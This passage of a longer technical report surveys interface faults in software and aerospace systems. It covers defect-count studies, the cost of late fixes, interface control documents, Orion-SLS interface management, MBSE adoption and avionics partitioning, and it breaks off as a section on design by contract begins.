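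The state marketplaces would make a much better comparison. They opened on the same day, under the same law, and used the same federal hub. Kentucky's and Connecticut's worked fairly well from the start, while Oregon gave up on its own and moved to the federal site. When GAO surveyed the states, they named strong project management and clear requirements among their lessons, but those are the states' own opinions. A stronger study would record how each state divided the work, who was responsible for integration and how much testing was done before launch, then check whether those differences matched the results.

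Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at four aircraft makers: Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing. The results ranged from very successful to severe delays and losses of quality. Four companies are too few to isolate a cause, but the successes show that dividing an aircraft among suppliers does not by itself lead to problems like the 787's.

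## Defect counts: how many faults lie at interfaces, and what late discovery costs

Accident boards and auditors usually start with a project that went wrong, whereas a defect count uses a project's own repair records. It covers the faults the staff found, harmless or not, so it can show what share of them lay at interfaces. Three counts from the 1980s and early 1990s put this share at 39, 49 and 68 per cent. All three used the same one-sentence definition of an interface fault, but the people sorting the faults had to rely heavily on their own judgement to apply it.

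### Three counts

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a satellite mission-planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly in Fortran. Programmers filled in a form whenever they changed the code, and over 33 months these forms recorded 215 errors in 370 modules. Interface errors made up 39 per cent of the total, and the next largest group, mistakes in calculation, made up 19 per cent.

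They counted an error as an interface error if it involved something outside the module that the module used. Their examples were an incorrect call to another routine and an incorrect declaration of a block of shared memory. They warned that another analyst might have interpreted the categories differently.

Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist found that interface faults made up 68 per cent of the faults they studied in a large real-time system, one that has to respond within set times. They published early results in 1985 and the completed analysis in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987).

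Perry and Stieg later surveyed AT&T programmers about faults they had fixed in a system of more than a million lines (*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, 1992). The programmers assigned each design or coding fault to one of 22 types. The researchers then classed 16 of those types as interface faults, which made up 49 per cent of the total. Interface faults took longer to fix than the others, so they accounted for 56 per cent of the repair effort.

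The programmers returned about two-thirds of the questionnaires. They answered from memory, up to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow the researchers to check the answers.

The 49 per cent figure depends heavily on how the types are grouped. The interface group includes bad error handling, poor design or use of data structures, and clashes over shared data, all of which can happen inside one module. Without these and two similar types, the share falls to 36 per cent. If only "interface complexity" and "protocol" count, it is 12 per cent. The share could also be higher, because Perry and Stieg left out the most common type, which covered inadequate functions within a "module or subsystem". A subsystem can contain many modules, so some of those faults may have lain between modules. Including the whole type would raise the share to 74 per cent.

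### One fault under two definitions

The SM_FORCES program wrote the thruster data for Mars Climate Orbiter in the wrong unit, a fault that one count of interface errors might include and another might leave out. Basili and Perricone would probably have called it an interface error, because the program used an external data file.

If an analyst counts a fault as an interface fault only when the repair changes more than one part, the fault in SM_FORCES no longer qualifies, because one conversion in that program would have corrected it.

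The satellite planning program shows how much this choice can matter. Basili and Perricone also recorded how many modules each correction affected, after combining repeated instances of the same mistake. Of 174 errors, 155 needed a change to only one module. By this definition, just 11 per cent of the errors were at interfaces, compared with 39 per cent under the other. (The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 39 per cent counts repeated instances separately.)

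Both definitions are reasonable. The broader one is better for measuring how often programmers misunderstand things outside their own module, and the narrower one is better for measuring how often several teams must change their code together. Researchers who count the failures of AI agents working together face the same choice.

### Do smaller modules have more errors?

Basili and Perricone were surprised to find that short modules had more errors per line. Modules with up to 50 executable lines had 16 errors per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 200 had 6.4. They thought the most plausible explanation was that interface errors are spread evenly over modules of every size. If each module has roughly the same number, a short one will have more per line, and dividing a program into smaller modules will add interface errors.

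This would matter a lot for a system made of many small services, but the evidence is limited because only three of the 370 modules had more than 200 executable lines. The researchers also suggested that programmers might have taken more care over long modules, or that long modules still contained undetected errors.

### Missing information

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft looked at why errors had survived until integration and system testing. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Lutz classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz then traced each fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake more likely.

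Software that performed a function incorrectly made up the largest group, with 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of Galileo's. Interface faults were a separate, smaller group, but Lutz defined them more narrowly than Perry did. Lutz classed a module's failure to check whether incoming data were reasonable as an omitted operation, and might have classed the Ariane 5 overflow the same way.

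Lutz found that safety-related errors came mostly from requirements that did not match what the system needed and from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. The great majority of interface faults came from miscommunication between a development team and people outside it, often the systems engineers. Miscommunication within teams caused far fewer. Lutz recommended that projects maintain communication across teams when they divide up responsibility for the software.

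In the AT&T survey, too, about 80 per cent of the faults that programmers blamed on missing or incomplete requirements were interface faults. Ambiguous requirements led slightly more often to faults inside a module than to interface faults. Nothing prompts programmers to ask about a missing requirement, whereas programmers who read an ambiguous one at least know that the subject exists. A 1991 study of four products, summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022), also traced two major patterns of error to misunderstood hardware or software interfaces.

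More recent work on spacecraft and aircraft mostly collects known incidents, so it shares the main weakness of accident reports. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 and attributed 40 per cent of them to missing code. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, also found that most errors discovered late in large projects were omissions. Missing code can be an interface problem, as it was on Mars Polar Lander, but working out how many of these incidents were interface faults would require going back to each one. Prause (2024), in *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, noted of a collection of more than two dozen mishaps that even the attribution to software can be doubtful.

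For each interface fault, the AT&T programmers could name the one measure that would have been most useful in preventing it. They chose walk-throughs, informal sessions in which people work out how the parts of an application interact, for roughly one fault in four. They chose formal interface specifications for only about one in nine, and formal requirements for about the same number. These are opinions, and Perry and Stieg suspected a general American bias against formal methods. Still, the programmers tended to choose formal measures for faults that took longer to fix.

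### Does a late correction cost more?

Engineers often say that a defect becomes far more expensive to correct the later it is found. Much of this belief goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published cost data in the 1970s and 1980s. *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs*, by the software author McConnell, cites a finding by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that correcting an early error late in a project costs 50 to 200 times as much as correcting it soon after it was made. The finding applied to errors in things like requirements and architecture, on which a lot of later work depends, and not to every typing mistake.

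McConnell (2001) saw no sign in industry data that the pattern had changed. But that same year, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems.

A 2004 NASA paper by Stecklein and colleagues, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the cost of correcting a requirements error at each stage of a project, with the cost at the requirements stage set to 1.

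| Stage at which people find the error | Relative cost of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Building | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

So an error that would cost $1,000 to correct in the requirements might cost between $21,000 and $78,000 during integration. The ranges are wide because the study combined three methods. One added up the costs of individual repairs, another broke down a project's total cost, and the third worked from a hypothetical project. All three assumed a system of hardware and software comparable to a large spacecraft, so the figures are estimates for that kind of project, not measurements of the same error at five stages.

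People tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the figures. Astadia's *Project Failure*, a company blog post, presents a single set of multiples (8, 16, 21 and 29) as NASA's experience.

Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the general claim that delay makes defects harder to fix in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). They used records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose teams had logged the time spent on each defect. Fixing defects in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing them soon after they arose. The researchers suggested that the effect might now occur only in certain kinds of projects.

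This is better evidence about ordinary software than the NASA estimates are, because it comes from recorded working time on many projects. It is weak evidence about spacecraft, though. The teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and they didn't have to rebuild hardware. Repair time also excludes the damage a defect does before anyone corrects it. Mars Polar Lander had already been lost when engineers fixed its fault for the next lander with one line of code.

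Another problem with comparing early and late defects, particularly in the older data, is that the defects found late may simply be harder ones. In the two new modules with the most errors, Basili and Perricone recorded an average of 32 hours for each of eight misunderstood or incorrect requirements, and half an hour for each of three mistakes in design or coding. If misunderstood requirements get past early tests, as the unit error in the river example did, late errors will appear to take more work even when the delay itself adds none.

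Perry and Stieg reported that AT&T's internal cost data, which they did not publish, agreed with Boehm's. In their survey, 78 per cent of the design and coding faults took five days or less to fix, even though testers found them after coding was done. But they had no figures for the overhead of a late repair, such as getting everyone to agree, rebuilding the affected pieces and booking the test laboratory. This overhead is probably larger for an interface fault, since more than one team may have to agree and test again. It is also larger when the parts are physical, as Airbus found with the A380's wiring.

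### Joining models before the parts exist

If late correction is expensive, it would help to integrate the parts before anyone builds them. Engineers try to do this with virtual integration. Each supplier describes its part in a machine-readable model, including the data it sends and receives, their units, and how long each operation takes. Engineers then join the models and run automatic checks on the combined system, repeating them as the designs become more detailed.

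Some of the checks compare the two sides of a connection. If one model gives its output in feet and the next takes its input in metres, the software reports the mismatch. Other checks cover properties of the whole system, such as response time. Suppose an aircraft must respond to a sensor within 50 milliseconds. The sensor takes 20, the network 15 and the control program 30, and each supplier has kept within its own limit. The total is still 65 milliseconds, and testing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

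The aerospace industry's main effort of this kind was the System Architecture Virtual Integration programme, sponsored by a research consortium that included Boeing and Airbus. It used AADL, a standard language for describing a system's software and hardware. In a 2018 report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Jörgen Hansson, Steve Helton and Peter Feiler estimated a saving of $2.4 billion out of $9.2 billion, or 26 per cent, for a system with 27 million lines of code.

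That figure is a forecast, and not a disinterested one, since Feiler had led the technical work on AADL. Nearly all the saving comes from finding requirements errors early, which assumes that they become more expensive to fix over time. Menzies and colleagues questioned that assumption, but it is fairly plausible for a new airliner, given the hardware and the number of companies involved. A small software team that can rebuild and test its whole product in an afternoon would gain much less from finding errors early.

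Virtual integration can find only mismatches in properties that are included in the models. Declared units are easy to check, but the false signal caused by the jolt from Mars Polar Lander's legs would have been missed unless an engineer had thought to model it. HealthCare.gov's identity system would have passed if its model had used the same low traffic estimate as its design.

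## Engineering practice: interface control documents and who manages them

Projects that don't use virtual integration usually record what passes between two parts in an interface control document. The teams responsible for the two parts both approve it, and neither may change it alone. Mars Climate Orbiter's programmers had a correct interface specification and did not use it, so a project also needs people who keep such documents accurate and test the parts against them. Engineers call this work interface management.

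### From finding an interface to testing it

NASA's handbook and the US equivalent for military projects, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2021), describe the work in general terms. Vipavetz and colleagues give a more practical account. Their example is MISSE-X, a platform for exposing new materials to space on the outside of the International Space Station. Together the three describe six main steps:

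1. Identify the interfaces. Engineers go through the system's whole life and note each place where it meets something else. On the way to the station, MISSE-X would need only enough power to survive. Once installed, it would also need commands and a data link.
2. Assign an owner. The whole team is responsible for making the system work, but one named person is accountable for each interface requirement. A custodian looks after each control document.
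3. Write the requirements in pairs. If one part has to supply power, the other has to run on that power. Vipavetz and colleagues reject requirements such as "the system shall interface per document XYZ", because somebody would then have to design for, and test against, the entire document.
4. Agree the control document. The two teams negotiate the details, such as the voltage and which pin carries which signal. They also write down who supplies the bolts, which people sometimes forget to record.
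5. Control changes. Once the teams have approved a version, anyone who wants to alter it has to submit a request.
6. Verify both sides. Each team tests its part against the control document, and the owner signs off the result before anyone joins the real parts. Teams often connect their part to a simulator first. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interfaces*, a list of checks for space programmes, asks for validated simulators, because an unchecked one can repeat its author's misunderstanding.

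The Pentagon's guidebook also covers who owns the interface control document. If the defence department publishes the document itself, it controls the interface and doesn't need a licence from any company to use it. NASA's reviewers of the Huygens radio link had no such control and never saw the receiver's specifications.

### One entry, line by line

The reading from the river gauge might appear in a control document like this (the values are invented):

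| Line | Entry | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Name | River level: height of the water surface above the river bed at the gauge | |
| Unit | Metres, to two decimal places | Unit error |
| Valid range | 0.00 to 15.00. The gauge program marks anything else "doubtful" | Out-of-range value |
| Update rate | One reading every 5 minutes | Failed sensor, if readings stop |
| Time stamp | Time of measurement, not of writing | Failed sensor, if an old reading repeats |
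| Validity flag | "Valid" or "doubtful". A reading is doubtful if the gauge reports a fault or differs from a second gauge by more than 0.20 m | Failed sensor |
| Behaviour after a fault | Gauge program: leave the level blank, but keep sending the time and the flag. Warning program: call the duty officer after two doubtful or missing readings, and never treat a blank as zero | Failed sensor |

None of these lines helps until somebody tests against it. To check the unit, a tester could hold the water at exactly 3 metres and look for 3.00 in the file. A program that writes feet would produce 9.84.

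The range line is a much weaker defence against the same mistake. A level of 9.84 metres is possible, so the program would accept it, and the range check would catch the error only when the river was more than 15 feet deep. The line is more useful for stating the limits of what a part can handle. If a control document for the Ariane inertial unit had given the highest horizontal velocity its software could handle, engineers could have compared that figure with the new rocket's trajectory.

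Sensor failures take up several lines because sensors fail in different ways. A gauge that stops sending is easy to notice, but one that sticks at 2.10 metres can keep sending readings on time and within the valid range, and only the comparison with the second gauge will reveal the fault.

### Working groups, matrices and change boards

The teams settle these details in an interface working group of technical staff from each side. An aerospace standard from SAE International requires formal agreements that give the members authority to take part in decisions. Without that authority, an engineer could agree to a connector and a manager could then withdraw the agreement. On US military projects, the government settles any dispute that the working group cannot, according to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an older defence department handbook.

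To work out who needs to attend, engineers can draw a matrix with every part listed down the side and again across the top. Each cell records how the part in that row affects the part in that column. For the flood-warning system, it might look like this:

| | Gauge | Recorder | Warning program | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | – | Sends level | | Draws current |
| Recorder | Tells it when to measure | – | Sends file of readings | Draws current |
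| Warning program | | Asks for extra readings | – | |
| Battery | Supplies power | Supplies power, gives off heat | | – |

Anyone fitting a different battery can see from the bottom row that the change affects the gauge and the recorder. The warning program is not in that row, but it will get no readings if the battery fails, so people also have to follow effects from one row to the next. An empty cell means only that nobody has identified an interaction.

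A change board decides whether to accept a change after considering its effect on the cost, the schedule and the other parts. When an interface needs approval from all sides, NASA requires the decision to be unanimous. This protects each side from surprises, but it also lets any side hold up a change.

Jellicorse and Rahman's *Assessment of the Orion-SLS Interface Management Process* describes how NASA managed the interfaces between its Orion spacecraft and the SLS, the rocket that launches it. NASA ran them as separate programmes, with different centres and contractors. A joint working group usually met every week. Two boards made the final decisions, one led by the programmes' chief engineers and the other by their managers.

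At first, engineers submitted changes for formal review without showing them to the working group. Reviewers from other teams then found unwanted effects, even from changes that had seemed small, and the proposals went back and forth. The group therefore required everyone to present every change to it first, including those that other joint meetings had already agreed on.

### Why two signatures are not enough

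Two people can sign the same entry but understand it differently, and the programmers may never read it. For example, both teams could sign the river entry as it stands even if the gauge's team plans to send an average over five minutes and the other team expects a single measurement.

The Orion and SLS group had trouble explaining to the test teams when its requirements for abnormal conditions applied, so it drew diagrams that followed each situation step by step, showing what the spacecraft and rocket did and where events could take a different course. The test teams used these diagrams to design their tests. The requirements document also gave the rationale for each requirement, including where and when the requirement applied. Mars Polar Lander's rule about early sensor readings had no such explanation.

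The group had to change its test plans several times. Jellicorse and Rahman write that each programme first planned to verify its own requirements, including those for the interface. The next plan was to test both sides of the computer connection together in one laboratory in Denver, using Orion's electronics and an emulator of the rocket's. But the emulator lacked some of the controllers needed to verify the rocket's requirements, so the programmes decided to run the same test in Denver for Orion and in Huntsville for the rocket, and compare the reports.

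That raised the question of whether it was the same test. The group eventually had both programmes agree beforehand on which flight situations to reproduce, what to measure and what values to expect. If each side got the expected values, comparing the reports was almost trivial. Agreeing on expected values is a stronger check than a signature, because two teams that read a requirement differently will probably predict different results.

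The group also met in person two or three times a year. At these meetings it resolved many disputes that it had not settled in long telephone conferences.

### Evidence that the practice works

Jellicorse and Rahman led the working group they assessed. They report sizable savings in cost and time from presenting every change to the group, but give no figures. The rocket launched Orion successfully for the first time in November 2022, which is encouraging, but one flight cannot show how much the working group contributed.

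The Construction Industry Institute's *Interface Management* offers a better comparison, based on interviews with staff on 46 construction projects. Projects with little interface management tended to have higher and more variable cost growth, with more extreme cases. The projects that managed interfaces systematically also tended to be larger and to involve more parties. The result is more impressive because such projects might be expected to go worse. But they may also have had better managers, and a correlation across 46 projects can't show whether the managers or the interface management made the difference.

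Audits and accident reports also support the practice. For example, the Mars Climate Orbiter board found that the project had not completed its interface control process or had not done it rigorously. But investigators seldom check whether successful projects were any more careful. The AT&T programmers who fixed interface faults chose formal interface specifications as the best prevention for only about one fault in nine.

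The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering writes that, in its experience, programmes with an integration plan are more successful, but it gives no data. More convincing evidence would be a count of interface faults in similar projects with and without control documents, using a definition of a fault fixed in advance.

### Documents that go stale, and the model-based reply

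The main criticism of control documents is that they go out of date, as the documentation for Mars Pathfinder's wiring harness did. Compiling them also has a reputation for being tedious, as Dieter Scheithauer noted in slides published by INCOSE, and people tend to put off tedious work.

The MISSE-X team had to keep up with revisions to the space station's documents. It copied the relevant sections into a database and updated them as the station's managers approved changes, so that engineers did not each have to work out which revisions applied. Vipavetz and colleagues call these copies "shadow documents".

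Another criticism is that interface control documents record form better than behaviour. Engineers can easily write down the unit and range of a value, but describing what each side does if a message arrives late or twice, or if the other computer has just restarted, is much harder.

Supporters of model-based systems engineering would keep the interface in a model instead. The model would store the unit, range and timing of the river level once, with links to the requirements on both programs. Software could then produce an up-to-date control document, list the parts that a change affects and, as in virtual integration, report a mismatch between the two sides. The model can also include diagrams of behaviour like those the Orion and SLS group drew, and some methods also check each side's assumptions automatically.

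Many of these models use a language called SysML. The Pentagon's engineering office, now called OUSW(R&E), has issued guidance (2026) on moving to SysML version 2, which includes a standard way for other software to use the model.

One large example is the combat system on most US and Australian submarines, which has had about 30 subsystems and 2,800 interface requirements. Rogers and Mitchell (2021) write in *MBSE delivers significant return on investment in evolutionary development of complex SoS* that engineers process thousands of change requests for each yearly update. The programme moved its requirements from spreadsheets to a database and then to a SysML model.

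Mitchell (2014), in *Transitioning the SWFTS Program Combat System Product Family*, reported that a pilot study had projected a possible 13 per cent cut in the cost of processing an update. According to SEBoK's *Submarine Warfare Federated Tactical Systems*, each major improvement brought a substantial return on investment. But SEBoK cites Mitchell's two papers for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

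### Adoption studies from 2025 and 2026

*MBSE in the High-Tech Equipment Industry* (Hendriks, van den Aker and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the Dutch research organisation TNO held with ASML, Philips, Thales and other companies. The participants thought interfaces were a practical place to start using models, because a company can treat each part as a closed box instead of modelling everything inside it. The benefits should also appear early, since so many problems arise during integration.

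Hendriks and colleagues also found that companies often have no explicit process for controlling their internal interfaces. Participants warned that even a well-defined model can become obsolete without clear owners and control over changes. Moving from a document to a model therefore does not by itself prevent stale information.

*Digital Engineering Transformation as a Sociotechnical Challenge* (2025), a review of obstacles to digital engineering in US defence, also found that incompatible tools, inconsistent standards and poor data management made it harder to control versions and trace requirements, two tasks that a shared model should make easier.

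In *A Review of DoW Systems Engineering Modernization Activity*, Alexander, Ofori and LeGrande (2026) summarise five years of work for the Pentagon. They find that model-based systems engineering succeeds because of good systems engineering, and that the method "itself will not create value". All three work for or under contract to the office promoting the change, so they had little reason to play down its benefits. They also include research showing that programmes lack guidance on how to govern shared models, although according to the same research, continuing to rely on documents will delay decisions.

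*The State of MBSE* (2026), a report by the consultancy Lifecycle Insights, surveyed 145 engineering leaders and executives between late 2025 and early 2026 about model-based systems engineering (MBSE). It found that 48 per cent expected better traceability, the ability to follow a requirement through to the design and tests, but only 9 per cent had achieved it. Similarly, 67 per cent expected better collaboration and 24 per cent had achieved it. These gaps are large, though the figures reflect leaders' impressions and some companies may still have been introducing the method.

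The consultancy thinks the main obstacle is that people have to learn systems thinking and SysML at the same time. This is a particular problem at an interface, because both sides have to understand the record. A supplier whose engineers cannot read the model will still want a document, and somebody will have to make sure the supplier is using the latest version.

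## Engineering practice: containing faults on shared aircraft computers

An interface control document covers what two parts are supposed to exchange. Two programs on the same computer can also affect each other in ways nobody planned, for example when one writes into the other's memory or uses up the processor's time. When aircraft designers began to put many functions on shared computers, they dealt with this problem by partitioning, which gives each program a protected share of the computer's memory and time.

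### From separate boxes to shared computers

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and flight management. The computers exchanged data but shared little else, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread. The drawback, according to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), was the amount of equipment. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions, and they all needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. One faulty processor could ground the aircraft, because processors for other functions could not take over its work.

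The separation also caused a control problem. Engine thrust and nose pitch both affect an aircraft's speed and height, but the autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, so each kept disrupting the other, especially in turbulence. Rushby thought this division, largely a historical accident, was one reason for the complicated autopilot modes that confused pilots.

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) is the alternative, in which many functions share processors and networks. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) cites the Boeing 777 as an early success. The 787's "common core system" uses an operating system from the software company Wind River, according to the company's *Safety-Critical Software Development for Integrated Modular Avionics* (2022).

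On a shared computer, unlike in separate boxes, a faulty program can corrupt other programs' memory or stop them from running. Sharing also affects how much checking each program needs. Aviation rules require the most rigorous development for software whose failure could be catastrophic. If a minor maintenance program could make the pilots' displays fail, its developers would have to meet the same standard as the displays' developers. Partitioning prevents this interference, so the maintenance program's developers can meet a lower standard.

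### Protected memory and fixed windows

ARINC 653 is the usual standard for partitioning. Its first part, ARINC's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface* (2005), defines a partition as roughly equivalent to a program that has the computer to itself, with its own data and settings.

Partitioning in space protects memory. Each partition has fixed areas of memory, and at most one partition may write to each area. A hardware unit checks every address a program tries to use. A small piece of trusted software, the kernel, sets the limits for that unit, and ordinary programs cannot change them.

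Time partitioning protects access to the processor. The operating system repeats a fixed-length schedule, called the major time frame, and each partition runs only in its own windows. Partitions have no priorities, so an important program cannot take time from a less important one.

For example, three programs might share a processor with a major time frame of 100 milliseconds (the programs and figures are invented):

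| Window (milliseconds) | Program |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | Flight display |
| 15 to 35 | Fuel monitoring |
| 35 to 50 | Spare |
| 50 to 65 | Flight display |
| 65 to 90 | Maintenance log |
| 90 to 100 | Spare |

The maintenance program normally needs 18 milliseconds, so it starts at 65 and finishes at 83. One day it has an unusually long list of faults to record and needs 40. At 90 milliseconds a timer interrupts it, and the kernel saves the program's state and takes back the processor. The flight display starts the next frame on time. The maintenance program gets its next window at 165 milliseconds, does the remaining 15 milliseconds of work and finishes at 180, almost a full frame late.

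Without the timer, the program would have run until millisecond 105 and delayed the display by 5 milliseconds. If the program had been stuck in an endless loop, the display would never have run again.

The same rule applies to the display program, which the timer would stop after 15 milliseconds even if the pilots needed its result. Somebody therefore has to work out the longest time each program can take and make its window large enough. The protection also leaves some capacity unused. In this schedule the processor is idle for 25 milliseconds in every 100, and the maintenance program could not use that time when it needed more.

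### Stopping a faulty program

The timer keeps a faulty program from delaying the others but does not repair it. The health monitor, a part of the operating system, responds to errors according to tables the engineers have filled in beforehand. It can restart or shut down one partition, several partitions, or the whole computer module. A partition that has been shut down keeps its windows in the schedule, so the timing of the others does not change. A restarted program can look up why it restarted, which helps it avoid failing and restarting forever.

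The engineers can therefore choose a different response for each program. They might shut down the maintenance log after an error but restart the flight display. The Ariane 5 inertial units responded to every error by stopping the processor.

If a program loses the processor while using a shared device, it may still hold the device, and the kernel may find the device in an inconsistent state if it seizes it. Rushby therefore recommended that programs not share devices directly. Instead, a separate partition should control each shared device and check requests from other partitions. He gave the example of the Clementine spacecraft, where a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected data connection and a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

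The network needs protection too, because a program that sends messages continuously could crowd out other programs' messages. On networks built to the ARINC 664 standard, such as those on the A380 and the 787, engineers set a maximum message size and a minimum gap between messages for each link. If the limits are 500 bytes and 8 milliseconds, the link can carry at most 125 messages, or half a megabit, per second, which is 0.5 per cent of the capacity of a 100-megabit-per-second network. The sending equipment spaces the messages out, and the network's switches discard any that exceed the limits.

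### As if each function had its own computer

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" under which a partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and separate lines carry all messages between partitions. European and US regulators now ask for much the same. *Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), says that the main purpose of IMA certification work is to demonstrate isolation equivalent to that of separate computers.

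Rushby also gave a more practical version, because tests cannot be run on an imaginary computer. It requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. If that holds, a supplier can test its program on the real system while the other partitions are empty or contain stand-ins, and the results will still apply once the real programs are installed. He acknowledged that this version needs qualifying, because most programs are meant to affect each other by exchanging data.

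Showing that a system meets the standard is hard because engineers have to prove that something does not happen. For memory, they have to show that the kernel sets the limits correctly and restores everything in the processor when it switches between programs. This depends on accurate processor documentation, and Rushby cited a list of 102 bugs reported up to 1995 in one Intel processor family. Engineers also have to find any route around the protection. Some devices can bypass the hardware unit that checks addresses and write directly to memory, so engineers have to restrict them separately. For time, they have to show that each program gets its time windows on schedule, whatever the other programs do.

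The kernel that enforces the partitions needs at least as much scrutiny as the most critical program it protects. This is worthwhile if the kernel is small, because engineers can concentrate on it instead of checking every program against every other.

### Who has to show what

Different companies often supply the computer, its operating system and the programs. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft advisory circular, builds on an industry standard called DO-297 that divides the work into tasks:

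- The platform supplier develops the shared computer, its operating system and the partitioning, and documents what users may rely on.
- The application supplier states how much memory, time and communication its program needs, and verifies that the program keeps to the platform's rules.
- The integrator fills in the configuration tables and verifies that the complete set of programs complies with those rules.
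- The company applying for approval of the aircraft remains responsible for showing that everything works together, whatever approvals the parts already have.

EASA calls the platform's rules its usage domain, an exhaustive list of the conditions users must meet for the platform to perform as promised. The conditions might limit the number of windows in a frame or the size of a message. An application supplier can check its program against the list without knowing what the other suppliers are building.

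A platform that works this way is "composable", meaning that adding a program does not invalidate what engineers have verified about the others. In the three-program example, a supplier could replace the maintenance log without anyone retesting the flight display, as long as the new program fits within its memory and windows. The FAA makes an exception for programs that depend on each other's functions. If the display used a value from the maintenance log, engineers would still have to check what the new version sends.

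HealthCare.gov had no clear integrator until after its launch. On a shared aircraft computer, the integrator's role is hard to overlook because somebody has to fill in the tables before the programs can run.

### Processors with several cores

The schedule above is for a processor that runs only one program at a time. Most modern processors have several cores, which can run different programs at the same time. Each core has its own schedule, but the cores usually share memory, the cache (a small, fast store for data in frequent use) and the connections between them. When two cores need the same resource at once, one has to wait.

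Suppose the flight display takes 12 milliseconds of its 15-millisecond window when the other cores are idle. A program on another core then starts reading large amounts of data from memory, and the display needs 18 milliseconds. The timer cuts the display off before it finishes, so the other program has made it fail even though both stayed within their own memory and windows.

This also undermines the practice of testing a program with the other partitions empty, since its timing may be quite different when they are full. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) warns that programs can take much longer to run together than alone. For more critical software, it asks companies to identify each way programs can interfere with one another, verify their remedy, and show that total demand never exceeds the processor's capacity. It considers tests on the actual processor in its final configuration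 more likely to detect errors than simulations, because manufacturers keep the processor's internal workings secret.

Aircraft companies cannot easily avoid multi-core processors. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, write that phones, cars and data centres now drive the processor market, and aerospace has little influence over what manufacturers offer. IBM introduced the first multi-core processor in 2001, but aircraft began to use them only about 20 years later. Sharp and colleagues also note that EASA's guidance describes what a company has to show but leaves open how to show it. UK defence authorities still treat safety-critical uses of these processors as novel.

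### Old data and wrong data

The 787 has had a fault in the shared system itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) reported that after 51 days of continuous power, the aircraft's common core system could stop checking for out-of-date data. If a network switch then also failed, the pilots' displays could show old values as if they were current. Both pilots might see the wrong airspeed with no sign of a failure, and lose the stall or overspeed warning too. The network carried all the flight-critical data, so the same fault could affect altitude, attitude and engine readings.

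The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at regular intervals in 196 US aircraft, which took about an hour of work each time. It called this an interim measure. IOActive's *A Reverse Engineer’s Perspective on the Boeing 787 ‘51 days’ Airworthiness Directive*, a blog post by a security researcher, found little information in the directive about the cause. The directive describes what could happen and does not mention any accident.

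Partitioning would not have helped here, because an old airspeed reading has the right format and interferes with nothing. Rushby described a defence proposed by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. Suppose the oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second and the reading is guaranteed to within 0.5 per cent. The reading is then valid for half a second, after which the receiver can reject it. The sender sets the expiry time because it has the information about how fast the temperature can change. The receiver still needs a working clock and a working check of the expiry time.

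An expiry time does not catch a fresh value that is wrong. Even if a perfectly partitioned computer had connected the vane to MCAS on the 737 MAX, the false angle would have arrived on time and undamaged. In slides titled *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby warned of "unintended consequences of intended interaction channels". Partitioning closes only unintended channels, so data on the intended ones still need a separate check, such as the sensor comparison in the MAX's revised software.

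Partitioning also doesn't help when every copy of a program contains the same error, as with the two identical inertial units on Ariane 5. The 787 had a fault of this kind in its generator control units, which are separate from its shared computers. The FAA (2015) found that after 248 days of continuous power, a counter in the units' software would overflow and all the units would shut down the generators' output together, which could leave the aircraft without AC power. The figure matches a common type of counter that stores hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit number and overflows after 248.6 days.

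These units were already separate, so they would have met Rushby's standard and still failed at the same moment. Restarting them on different days would probably have kept them from all failing at once, but each would still have contained the error. The FAA first required airlines to switch off the power periodically, and its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software.

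## Theory: contracts between components

The generator control units on the 787 worked correctly for 248 days at a time. If airlines had known this limit, they could have compared it with how long they left their aircraft switched on. Computer scientists would put the limit in a contract, a statement of what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Engineers can then compare each component's guarantees with its neighbours' assumptions before connecting them, and software can do much of this checking.

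### Design by contract

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer built contracts into a programming language called Eiffel and named the method design by contract. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, compare it to a contract between people, with obligations and benefits. It uses three kinds of statement:

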